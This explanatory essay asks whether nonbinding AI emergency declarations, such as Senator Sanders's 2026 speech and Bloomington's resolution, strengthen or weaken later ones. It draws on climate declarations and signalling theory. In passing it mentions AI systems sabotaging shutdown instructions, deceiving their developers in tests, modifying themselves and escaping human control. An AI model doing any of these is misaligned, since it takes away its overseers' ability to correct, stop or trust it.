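# Would a nonbinding AI emergency declaration help or devalue later ones?

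## What a nonbinding emergency declaration is and what is in dispute

A nonbinding emergency declaration is a formal statement by a legislature, or one of its members, that an emergency exists. It creates no powers, duties or spending. Councils and parliaments have made hundreds about climate change since 2016, and some American politicians now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out that the speech changed no law and no vote followed.

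People who want governments to restrain advanced AI can disagree about whether nonbinding emergency declarations are wise. Supporters expect them to draw attention, bring allies together and prepare for real measures. Critics expect them to produce token responses and make the issue partisan, and they worry that the word "emergency" will lose its force. The disagreement matters most to people who expect a more serious moment later, when a government will have to issue a declaration that activates real powers or gets people to act at once. An early declaration that does nothing by itself is still worth making if it makes the later one easier to issue and obey, but it is worse than no declaration if it leads people to dismiss the later one.

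### Four acts that share one word

The simplest kind of "emergency declaration" is a politician's speech. In April 2019 Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, declared a climate emergency at her party's conference. Her speech bound nobody. It was followed by an act that did bind the government, which raised Scotland's target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from 80% to 100%, by 2045, as the law firm Pinsent Masons recorded in *The climate emergency will shape policy across the UK*. Sanders's declaration belongs in the same category as Sturgeon's speech, as does the statement "This is an emergency," which Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote about AI in September 2026, according to Common Dreams.

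A legislature can also adopt a resolution. The UK Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019 by approving a motion from the opposition Labour Party that did not bind the government. Michael Gove, the environment secretary, responded that "actions, not words" would decide success. The European Parliament passed a similar resolution that November. Such a resolution has no more legal force than a speech, but it carries more political weight because it needs a majority, or at least no majority against it, and so gives some idea of how many members are willing to be associated with the claim.

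An executive declaration that activates statutory powers differs from a nonbinding one, though its text may read much like a speech. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump declared a "National Energy Emergency". Federal agencies then relied on it to keep coal plants from retiring and to scale back environmental reviews, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). The declaration also made available a waiver in the Defense Production Act, a law under which the president can direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only that a declared national emergency exist.

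Gioino wrote that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the 1976 law that governs such declarations. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found in an older count that 123 statutory powers may become available when the president declares a national emergency and 13 more become available when Congress does. A declaration by Congress could therefore have legal force if it took the form those statutes require, but a declaration by one senator could not.

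The remaining act is a statute that creates standby powers, which a legislature enacts in advance but which can be used only after a stated finding or event activates them. The best-known American example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict financial and commercial dealings after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In August 2023 the president used it to declare an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive military and surveillance technologies, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) extended that emergency in August 2026.

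No statute of this kind exists for an AI system that escapes control, but a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill in July that would create one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users or shut it down, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile,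 and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

The bill's sponsors argued that the government had recently needed such a power and lacked it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) said that the Commerce Department had "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models. Three months earlier, an opinion piece, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), found no proposed legislation for responding to a crisis when it hits. It argued that the state measures in California and New York were suited to ongoing oversight but not to crisis response.

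The Kill Switch Act does not require anyone to declare an emergency. An official's finding about an incident triggers its powers, and the resulting order binds the company whether or not the public is alarmed. Standby powers like these depend much less on people taking the word "emergency" seriously than a declaration that can only persuade. Devaluation is therefore mainly a concern where such powers do not yet exist, or where officials need political cover or public cooperation to use them.

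### Fast takeoff and the time available

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less, too quickly for ordinary legislation. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run many copies around the clock to build a better system, which then does the research faster. If scarce chips, slow experiments or long training runs hold the loop back, the rise takes years and legislatures can respond along the way.

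Congress is not designed to respond to a fast AI takeoff. Gioino reported that Sanders and Casar's bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026 and had not moved by early December. Sanders plans to start again in January with a new Congress. Such a delay is ordinary for a contested bill, but most of a fast takeoff could happen in that time.

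Even standby powers take time to use. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff lasts four months and that officials need the first two to be sure of what they are seeing. The declaration, the orders, the companies' compliance and any approach to foreign governments then have to fit into about eight weeks. A government in that position needs people to believe it the first time, because it has no time for a long series of hearings to win back people who have stopped listening.

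The speed of a takeoff is also an argument for declaring early. If officials recognize a takeoff only when it is well advanced, or never agree that one is happening, an early declaration may be the only one the public hears while there is still time to prepare. How much weight either argument deserves depends on how likely a fast takeoff is, and forecasters disagree about that.

### The six claims

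Supporters and critics each rest their case on three claims about cause and effect, and evidence could in principle support or undermine any of these claims.

Supporters first claim that a declaration raises an issue's salience, meaning how much attention the public and officials give it compared with other issues. Pinsent Masons described the purpose of the climate declarations as raising the profile of the problem and rallying the public behind stronger measures. A lasting rise in attention would support the claim if it were larger where a legislature declares an emergency than in similar places where it does not. A few days of headlines would be weak evidence, as would attention that was already rising, which is a difficulty in Sanders's case. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported from Sanders's prepared remarks that he would point to the discontent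 with AI that voters had already shown in the November midterms.

One hope for a declaration is that it will build a coalition by giving people who disagree about remedies something they can all sign. The British climate declarations look encouraging. By Pinsent Masons' count, from about 2020, 308 of 408 local authorities had made one, and all the main parties led councils on the list. But a long list of signatories is weak evidence of a coalition if signing required no sacrifice. Better evidence would be members from outside the original camp who sign and later vote for measures that do require sacrifice.

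Pre-authorization means making later action easier in advance. A legislature can do this legally by enacting standby powers, but a nonbinding declaration by definition enacts none. It might still pre-authorize action politically, because members who have voted that an emergency exists may find it awkward to refuse the means of dealing with it. Evidence for this would be legislatures that declared an emergency and then went further than comparable ones that had not, or politicians who invoked the earlier declaration when a difficult vote came. The order of events alone is weak evidence, since Scotland's tougher target came after Sturgeon's speech but her government might have set it anyway.

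Critics object to performative compliance, meaning plans, statements and committees that display a response without changing what is done about the danger. Pinsent Masons noted that a number of British councils declared a climate emergency and also opposed renewable energy projects in their own areas. That is embarrassing for the councils, but it doesn't show that the declarations did harm, because a declaration that achieves nothing leaves matters as they were. To show harm, critics would need evidence that the declarations replaced action by satisfying people who would otherwise have kept pressing for it.

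Partisan coding occurs when a position becomes a sign of belonging to one party, so that people judge it by who holds it. Sanders is an independent and a leading voice of the Democratic Party's progressive wing, and the headline on Gioino's article called his speech a preview of what Democrats plan for 2027. The test of the claim is whether Republican voters or legislators cool toward AI restrictions once they associate them with such a speaker. The sponsorship of the Kill Switch Act shows that the parties could still cooperate on a shutdown power, at least as of July 2026.

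The last claim is about credibility lost through false alarms, which are warnings that the audience believes were not followed by the danger they announced. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) reported that Sanders expected some people to call him an alarmist and allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much less people respond to a warning after earlier ones seemed to be false alarms, which researchers can measure.

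All six claims could be true at once. For example, a single speech might double the attention an issue gets and also lead the public to firmly associate it with one party. The dispute is therefore as much about how large the effects are as about whether they exist.

### Two meanings of "devalue"

Critics who say that an early declaration devalues later ones may mean that people will believe the next one less, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. That requires people to think the first alarm was wrong, which is hard to judge with AI. A tornado warning usually expires within about an hour, and everyone can then see whether a tornado came. A statement that AI is an emergency has no expiry, so each listener decides when, if ever, it has failed. Someone who expected disaster by spring may dismiss it in the summer, while someone who thought it was about the coming decade has no reason to.

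Alternatively, the word "emergency" may stop marking out exceptional cases even if nobody thinks its first use was a mistake. For example, the Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number of active US national emergencies at 48, though other counts differ. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows it was renewed as recently as November 2025. Hardly anyone would call the Iran emergency a false alarm, but it has become routine.

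Outside the economic powers act, the change is more recent. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, found surprisingly little abuse of presidential emergency powers before 2019. Diamond counted executive orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency", again excluding those under the economic powers act, and found Trump's second term on pace for six and a half times the average for a presidential term this century. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, objected that presidents have too often tried to turn powers meant for extraordinary crises into unlimited authority.

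The two kinds of damage need different repairs. A speaker whom people disbelieve can recover by being right, or by explaining honestly why the earlier warning was reasonable, but being right does not restore the force of a word that has become routine. Responsibility also differs, since presidents have done most of the diluting and one senator's speech adds very little. Critics of the AI declarations should probably concede that point, and supporters have to explain why such a heavily used word would still get anyone's attention.

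### Why the evidence is indirect

No study has measured how an earlier nonbinding declaration affects people's response to a later AI emergency declaration, because no later declaration has happened yet. The available evidence comes from other fields, each of which resembles the AI case only in some respects.

Climate emergency declarations are the closest in legal form to a nonbinding AI emergency declaration. There are hundreds of them, and places that declared can be compared with places that did not, so they are useful evidence on coalition building, pre-authorization and performative compliance. The comparison is weakened because councils that declare probably cared more about the climate to begin with. Climate declarations also have not had to get people to obey within days.

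Hazard warnings, such as those for tornadoes, can help show how alarms lose credibility, because forecasters issue them repeatedly to the same people and the outcome is soon known. But forecasters tell people in a particular place to do something specific, such as take shelter, and speeches about AI seldom include instructions that clear. The World Health Organization's emergency declarations are closer to an AI declaration in scale and pace, because the WHO addresses them to the whole world about threats that can grow within weeks. However, there have been few of them, and the outbreaks differed widely in severity and reach, so it is hard to tell whether a weaker response reflects fatigue with the alarm or a sober judgment that the latest outbreak is milder.

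US national emergencies are the best place to look for evidence that repeated declarations weaken later ones. But they carry legal powers that officials can use whether or not the public is impressed. Overuse may therefore do less harm there than it would to a nonbinding declaration, which relies only on persuasion.

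## The first AI declarations, in Bloomington and on the Senate floor

No American legislature appears to have voted that AI is an emergency, but two cases come close. In June 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, unanimously passed a resolution on the "existential risk" of AI, the risk that it could wipe out humanity, but did not call that risk an emergency. Senator Sanders did use the word in December, but he spoke only for himself. The Bloomington resolution can therefore give some idea of what a vote adds to a warning, and Sanders's speech can give some idea of what the word "emergency" adds.

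### The resolution Bloomington did not pass

Dave Rollo, a member of Bloomington's council, first proposed a resolution on AI in the summer of 2023. Under his draft, the Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the council would have urged federal representatives to seek international agreements and to impose a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) until someone could guarantee that it was aligned with human values and well-being. AGI is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. The city clerk would have sent copies of the resolution to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president. According to the Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023), Rollo expected no direct cost to the city and left it to federal representatives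 to work out how a moratorium would function.

The council debated the draft for an hour on a Wednesday evening, probably 26 July, since the text cites a magazine article from 20 July. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reported that about six hours before the debate, the council's attorney had emailed members to say that Indiana University, whose main campus is in the city, was worried about the effect on its technology research funding. The university did not specify the effect, and the vice provost who attended the meeting did not speak. At the meeting, the president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation urged the council to work with the university's researchers instead of "simply calling for a moratorium". A former mayor wrote to Rollo that he was "not sure this resolution sends a very good message".

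Rollo's colleagues mostly accepted the concerns about AI as legitimate but showed little enthusiasm for the resolution. Jim Sims asked what it could mean to align a machine with human values when people had been "pretty damn cruel to each other". Steve Volan did not expect the resolution to influence the state government, especially with the state's flagship university, normally an ally of the city, against it. Susan Sandberg was in favor, but Rollo saw that he probably would not get a majority and withdrew the draft. The council president told him that the discussion itself had accomplished some of what he wanted.

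Volan's objection bears directly on the hope that declarations build coalitions, because a resolution that can only persuade is worth less if it starts by turning a persuasive ally against its sponsors. The university evidently thought that even a symbolic vote by its home city, with no legal force, might cost it money.

### The unanimous vote of June 2026

Rollo tried again three years later with Resolution 2026-10. The Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026) records that all nine members voted for it on 10 June.

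The Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has six operative sections. In the first, the council urges elected officials at all levels to understand AI and its hazards, "including catastrophic risk". In the second, it calls on other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness of the dangers of AGI and developing "shared democratic safeguards". In the next three, it urges federal representatives to find out how serious the threat is and whether people could control a much more intelligent system, to impose a moratorium on AGI development unless AGI is guaranteed to pose no extinction risk, and to work on international agreements. In the last, it directs the city clerk to send out copies, which is the only binding instruction in the text.

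Bloomington's resolution does not use the word "emergency," so the council did not weaken the word, even if critics are right that each use does. The council also did not test whether nine members would have voted for a resolution that used it.

Several things had changed since 2023, and any of them could explain the result. Sims, Volan, Sandberg and the 2023 president had all left the council by 2026. The new president, Isak Asare, had co-written a strategic plan on AI for the city of Stockton, California, before he joined the council. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* reported that Rollo had also been in touch beforehand with the university's Luddy School, where researchers work on AI for human benefit and safety. It mentioned no objection from the university this time.

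Rollo also changed the argument for the resolution, dropping the clauses on job losses and misinformation to concentrate on extinction. The moratorium section no longer mentions human values, which leaves less room for the question Sims had asked. The preamble has more evidence, including tests in which AI models deceived their developers and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. Five days before the vote, according to a news report that the council cites, Anthropic had called for a global pause in developing the most powerful systems. That probably made it harder to argue that a moratorium would send the wrong message to the technology industry. Some of the added material was available before the first attempt failed, however. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement comparing extinction risk from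 AI with pandemics and nuclear war two months earlier, in May 2023.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence of agreement because members risked very little by voting yes. Later the same evening, the council split 5–4 over keeping cars off Kirkwood Avenue for part of the year. Closing a street helps some of the people who vote in council elections and hurts others, whereas a request to Congress affects hardly any of them.

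Bloomington's council also passes many resolutions about matters it does not control. In spring 2024 it opposed a pipeline elsewhere in Indiana and called for a ceasefire in Gaza. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed both resolutions, and the council overrode her. Thomson had written to council members that she would not sign anything that "distracts from the mission at hand", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington city council overrides mayor's LEAP pipeline resolution veto* (2024). Rollo defended the practice during the Gaza dispute, saying the city "has a long history of these resolutions", as The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council overrides mayor's veto of resolution on Gaza* reported. A governor or senator who regularly receives such resolutions has some reason to disregard the next one, whatever its subject.

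### From a resolution to a vetoed ban

The council called on other local governments to join it, but no other American council or state legislature appears to have adopted a comparable resolution by early December 2026. BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* describes the closest equivalent, a New York City Council hearing on 5 October at which technology executives and whistleblowers testified about the need for safeguards. A hearing doesn't commit a council to a position, and there is no sign that Bloomington prompted this one. But six months is a short time for others to follow, and climate declarations took years to spread to hundreds of councils.

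On 4 November the Bloomington council went further than the June resolution, voting 7–0, with two members absent, for an ordinance meant to be binding. It would prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within the city limits. Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign it, which in Indiana amounts to a veto. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, reported that Thomson doubted the city's legal authority and asked how it could enforce a ban without monitoring private digital activity. Thomson also warned against "creating unnecessary barriers" that would discourage investment in Bloomington. She acknowledged that AI carries risks, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). The council's first chance to override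 her, which would take six votes, came on 2 December, the day of Sanders's speech.

Supporters of declarations could point to this as an example of political pre-authorization. The council agreed in June that the danger was real, and in November it tried to address the danger with a ban, which no member voted against. But Rollo sponsored both measures and had been campaigning on the subject since 2023, so he might well have proposed the ban without the resolution. The seven members who voted for the ban may also have acted on the same beliefs that led them to support the resolution, in which case the earlier vote added nothing.

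The veto is easier to interpret. Thomson's worry about research and investment was much the same one that had sunk the 2023 draft. People seem not to have voiced it in June, when the council was only asking Congress to act, but they raised it again once the city proposed a ban. The unanimous vote had not settled the disagreement between people who fear superintelligence and people who want Bloomington to attract technology companies. Rollo tried to separate the two issues before the mayor's deadline, telling the council that superintelligence "hasn't yet arrived" and that his ordinance did not cover the AI that local firms and the university use. After the veto, he still hoped to agree on a version Thomson would sign.

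A city that bans a technology that does not yet exist can also be accused of performative compliance. Smith (2026) raised the problem of enforcement in the headline of his article for RedState, a conservative site, *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*. Sandweiss (2026), in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, reported that the ban's supporters wanted to prompt action elsewhere. On that view, the ban is another message to other governments, and it succeeds if any of them copy it. The mockery suggests a risk in using an ordinance to send a message, since people judge a law by whether anyone can enforce it and would not judge a resolution that way.

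### The bill behind Sanders's declaration

Sanders proposed a binding law before he declared an emergency, the reverse of Bloomington's order. He had been building up to both for most of the year. On 25 February he told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record, 2026). In August he wrote to the heads of three AI companies, asking them to pause development and warning that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will" (Common Dreams). On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

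The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Cabinet-level regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had safety rules in place. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

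*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much broader than the definition in Bloomington's ordinance, which covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" that can also improve itself. A critic could argue that some existing systems already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would ban products that people use now. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a regulator or a court would have to decide which systems it covered.

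Some people who worry about superintelligence did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking the subject seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. These disagreements were about what to do, and they arose before anyone in the Senate had declared an emergency. A declaration that named no remedy could have avoided them, but Sanders tied his to the bill.

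### The speech of 2 December

Sanders spoke on a Wednesday, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026) and most other outlets, although Giella put the speech on Tuesday. The key phrase in the prepared remarks published by Sanders's office is "in my view AI is a national emergency". Gioino compared this to shouting that you are bankrupt in a crowded office, which does not make you legally bankrupt. The comparison is fair as a point of law, but the words "in my view" presented the emergency as Sanders's own judgment, and he did not claim to be using a president's power.

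His only specific request to Congress was to pass legislation of the kind he and Casar had proposed. He also wanted senators to treat the alarms of AI researchers and executives "extremely seriously", listen to experts, and stand up to the industry's lobbying and campaign money. He did not ask the public to do anything in particular, and he named no event that would show the emergency was over.

According to Giella, he warned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being before saying that AI "could escape human control". He compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose products kill children and a restaurant that makes its customers ill, both of which the authorities would investigate or shut down. Such a broad list of reasons could attract people who care about employment but have no opinion about superintelligence. It also makes it less clear what the emergency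 is. Anyone declaring a later emergency because a system had actually escaped control would have to explain how it differed from an earlier one that included children's well-being.

Investigators could check one part of the speech fairly soon. Sanders pointed to recent outages that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and a communications system at the National Security Agency, and said they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. The Trump administration maintained that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. If investigators find ordinary technical faults, opponents will have an example of a false alarm, even though Sanders had said only that the outages might be a beginning. Evidence of AI-assisted attacks would make his warning more credible.

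The speech got national coverage at once. Sanders's staff had given the remarks to Axios beforehand, and Curi published a story that morning. By the end of the day, both progressive and conservative outlets had covered it. Common Dreams published *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), and Townhall ran a story by Bolt (2026) under a plain news headline, *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'*. Neither party's leaders appear to have issued a formal response in the first three days. In September, though, President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

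### An agenda for the new Congress

The speech changed no law. The best reply is that Sanders was talking about January, when he plans to reintroduce the bill. Gioino made both points in the same article. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so they will decide which bills get a vote and which chief executives have to testify. The idea behind the bill also has some support among incoming members. Curi noted that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has backed similar proposals.

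This reply is reasonable, but it overstates how much control Sanders will have over the bill. He is set to chair the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, where he can hold hearings on what AI does to jobs. But the bill is with the Commerce Committee, and a new version could well go there again. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. A hearing next year therefore seems quite likely, and a law much less so.

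It is also hard to say how much of this agenda is due to the declaration. Voters gave the Democrats their majority a month before Sanders spoke, and he would have had to reintroduce his bills anyway because bills expire at the end of each Congress. The speech may have moved AI up the new majority's list of priorities. Signs of that would be new cosponsors, or committee chairs other than Sanders taking up superintelligence, but neither could have happened in three days.

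In December 2010, Sanders held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest a deal extending tax cuts for the wealthy. Gioino recalled that the speech made Sanders a national figure and later became a book, but that the deal became law a week after the speech. Supporters of his AI declaration have more time, because Congress isn't about to vote on anything, but the 2010 speech is a reason not to treat attention to Sanders as progress for his bill.

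### What separates the two cases

Bloomington's resolution is the better evidence of agreement, because nine elected members backed it and any of them could have broken the unanimity by voting no. Sanders needed nobody's consent, so his declaration shows only what he thinks, which he had already made clear in February, August and September. But he asked for something definite, set out in a bill that members of Congress could read. Bloomington's resolution calls for a moratorium without specifying how it would work or who would enforce it.

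They also differ greatly in how much attention they received. Indiana Public Media covered the June vote in a few short paragraphs, while Sanders was in the national news before he spoke. The gap reflects the politicians' prominence rather than the word "emergency". Sanders is one of the best-known politicians in the country, and Rollo sits on the council of a mid-sized city. Within Bloomington, the November ban, not the June vote, reached a national conservative site and drew ridicule, and its sponsors didn't need the word to get that attention.

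A fairer test would compare coverage of the two speeches Sanders gave about AI on the Senate floor, in February and December. Even if the second got much more coverage, the declaration might not be the reason, because between the speeches he introduced the bill, the outages occurred, and voters approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centers, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. Any of these could have made editors more interested in what he had to say. The evidence from Bloomington has the same problem, because its council moved from a resolution to a ban during the same months, and its members were reading the same news.

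## What signalling theory says about a costless declaration

Sanders gave up very little by calling AI a national emergency, and Bloomington's council members risked very little by passing their resolution. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and listeners have no way to check it. Anyone can make such a statement whether or not it is true. Game theorists, who study how people act when the result depends on other people's choices, have found that ignoring cheap talk is sensible in some situations and a serious mistake in others.

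### When free talk informs

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagined a company that is about to give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, without knowing how able she is. If she would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and hate it if she weren't, she has no reason to lie, so the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and nobody monitors how well she does it, she will say she is able whether or not she is, and the company learns nothing by asking. There is no direct penalty for lying in either case, but only in the second would Sally want the company to believe her if she were lying.

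A legislator who would hate to see AI restricted unnecessarily is like Sally in the first case, because she wants people to believe in the danger only if it exists. A legislator who wants to restrain technology companies anyway is closer to the second case. Sanders is probably somewhere in between. He cited the risk of extinction, but he has other reasons to want AI regulated. Gioino noted that Sanders's office published a report in October 2025 warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. A listener who doubts that superintelligence is near can reasonably ask whether Sanders would have given much the same speech if he doubted it too.

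Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case where the speaker and the listener share some interests but not all. They showed that in equilibrium (when neither side would gain by behaving differently), the speaker conveys only which of several ranges the truth lies in. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

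Suppose the danger from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A senator knows the true value and wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher, and the public knows she wants this. If she announced a number, people would subtract 10, so she would add another 10, and soon people would learn nothing from her numbers. But she can still inform them by declaring an emergency or staying silent. If they expect her to declare whenever the danger is above 30, they will estimate it at 65 when she declares and at 15 when she doesn't. When the danger is exactly 30, she would like them to believe 40, and both estimates are 25 points away from that, so she has no preference between declaring and staying silent. She prefers to declare when the danger is above 30 and to stay silent when it is below, as the public expects.

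If she wanted people to overestimate the danger by 20 points, she would declare whenever it was above 10, and her declaration would raise the public's estimate only from 50 to 55. If she wanted them to overestimate it by 25 points or more, she would always declare, and nobody would learn anything. Even with the original 10-point bias, a more precise scale of three alarm levels would fail, because she would too often be tempted to choose a higher level than the true one. The vagueness of "emergency" is therefore not necessarily a fault, since people may not believe anything more precise from a biased speaker.

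*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested this model in a laboratory and found that messages tended to become less informative as the players' preferences diverged. But people communicate somewhat better than the theory implies. Farrell and Rabin observed that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

The same speech can therefore inform one listener and not another. A senator who shares most of Sanders's aims can learn something from how alarmed he sounds. But if a listener loses whatever the speaker gains, talk is no more useful than "babbling", as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Cheap Talk* puts it. In a babbling equilibrium, listeners ignore what the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listeners are right to ignore them.

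Farrell and Rabin noted that babbling is always a possible equilibrium, even between people who have every reason to trust each other. They thought it absurd in such cases because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the statement. This reasoning is less reassuring for "emergency" than for most words, because its ordinary meaning in American government now includes dozens of declarations that presidents renew every year. Even a well-meaning speaker could fail to convey that this emergency is different.

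### What one false alarm costs

Listeners often don't know how biased or careless a speaker is, so they judge by the speaker's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is uncertain about a speaker's motives. The speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

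Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much credibility a legislature might lose by raising a false alarm. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and any legislature declares an emergency in 90% of cases where it is. A careful legislature also declares one in 10% of safe cases, and a careless legislature in 50%. The audience doesn't know which kind of legislature it has and thinks the two equally likely, so it expects a declaration in 30% of safe cases.

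Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be dangerous, and the legislature would declare an emergency in 180 of them. It would also declare one in 240 of the 800 safe cases. People who hear a declaration should then put the chance of danger at 180 out of 420, or about 43%. That is more than double the 20% they assumed before, even though the legislature gave up nothing by declaring.

Suppose the danger never appears and the audience concludes that the alarm was false. A careless legislature is five times as likely as a careful one to raise a false alarm, so the chance that this one is careful falls from one in two to one in six. The audience now expects it to declare an emergency in about 43% of safe cases. If it declares one over a new danger, again with a 20% chance of being real, the audience's belief that the danger is real rises only to about 34%.

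The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing about the basic case.

| What the audience assumes | Belief after the first declaration | Belief after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 43% | 34% |
| Careless legislatures declare in 90% of safe cases | 31% | 22% |
| Careless legislatures declare in 15% of safe cases | 64% | 63% |
| A different body makes the second declaration | 43% | 43% |
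| The first danger is still present, and the second declaration rests on new evidence about it | 43% | 61% |
| Each declaration comes with separate evidence 100 times likelier if the danger is real | 99% | 98% |

The loss comes from the audience's uncertainty about the speaker. If careful and careless legislatures behave almost alike, a false alarm reveals little about which kind issued it. A false alarm also changes little if people have already made up their minds about the speaker. Someone who has thought for years that Sanders exaggerates won't discount him much further if this warning seems to fail, whereas a little-known senator could lose more credibility. In the basic case, most of the damage comes from the first false alarm. A second would lower belief only from 34% to 32%, and no number of them could push it below 31%, because even a legislature known to be careless declares more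 often when there is danger.

If people took a legislature's first declaration to describe a lasting condition, a quiet year doesn't refute it, so the legislature loses no credibility. A second declaration based on new evidence then raises belief further. If it only repeated the old evidence, belief would stay at 43%.

A new speaker is unaffected by an earlier speaker's record only if the audience judges the two separately. A president who declared an AI emergency in 2028 might lose no credibility over what one senator said in 2026. But people who think of "politicians" or "AI doomers" as a single group could hold Sanders's speech against anyone who sounds like him. Overwhelming independent evidence makes the speaker's record almost irrelevant, though in a fast takeoff officials may have to act before they have such evidence.

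A correct alarm would not restore trust in this example, because careful and careless legislatures are equally likely to declare when the danger is real. It would help if careful ones were also better at spotting real dangers. Otherwise, a legislature regains trust by staying quiet in cases that turn out to be safe, and three such cases would bring the chance that it is careful back to slightly above one half. A legislature that loses its credibility shortly before a fast takeoff won't have time to rebuild it this way.

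Fear of losing credibility can do harm too. A careful legislature might stay silent about dangers it believes are real. People would then trust its declarations but would not get one when they needed it. Yet some risk of losing credibility is useful. Without it, speakers would have less reason to avoid false alarms, and listeners would have less reason to pay attention.

### Why a vote, a sponsor or a deadline is more informative

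*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an action can be informative where words are not. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who meets the requirement keeps 1.25 after the cost of education, which is better than 1. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5, and so does better without the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are worth more is therefore correct.

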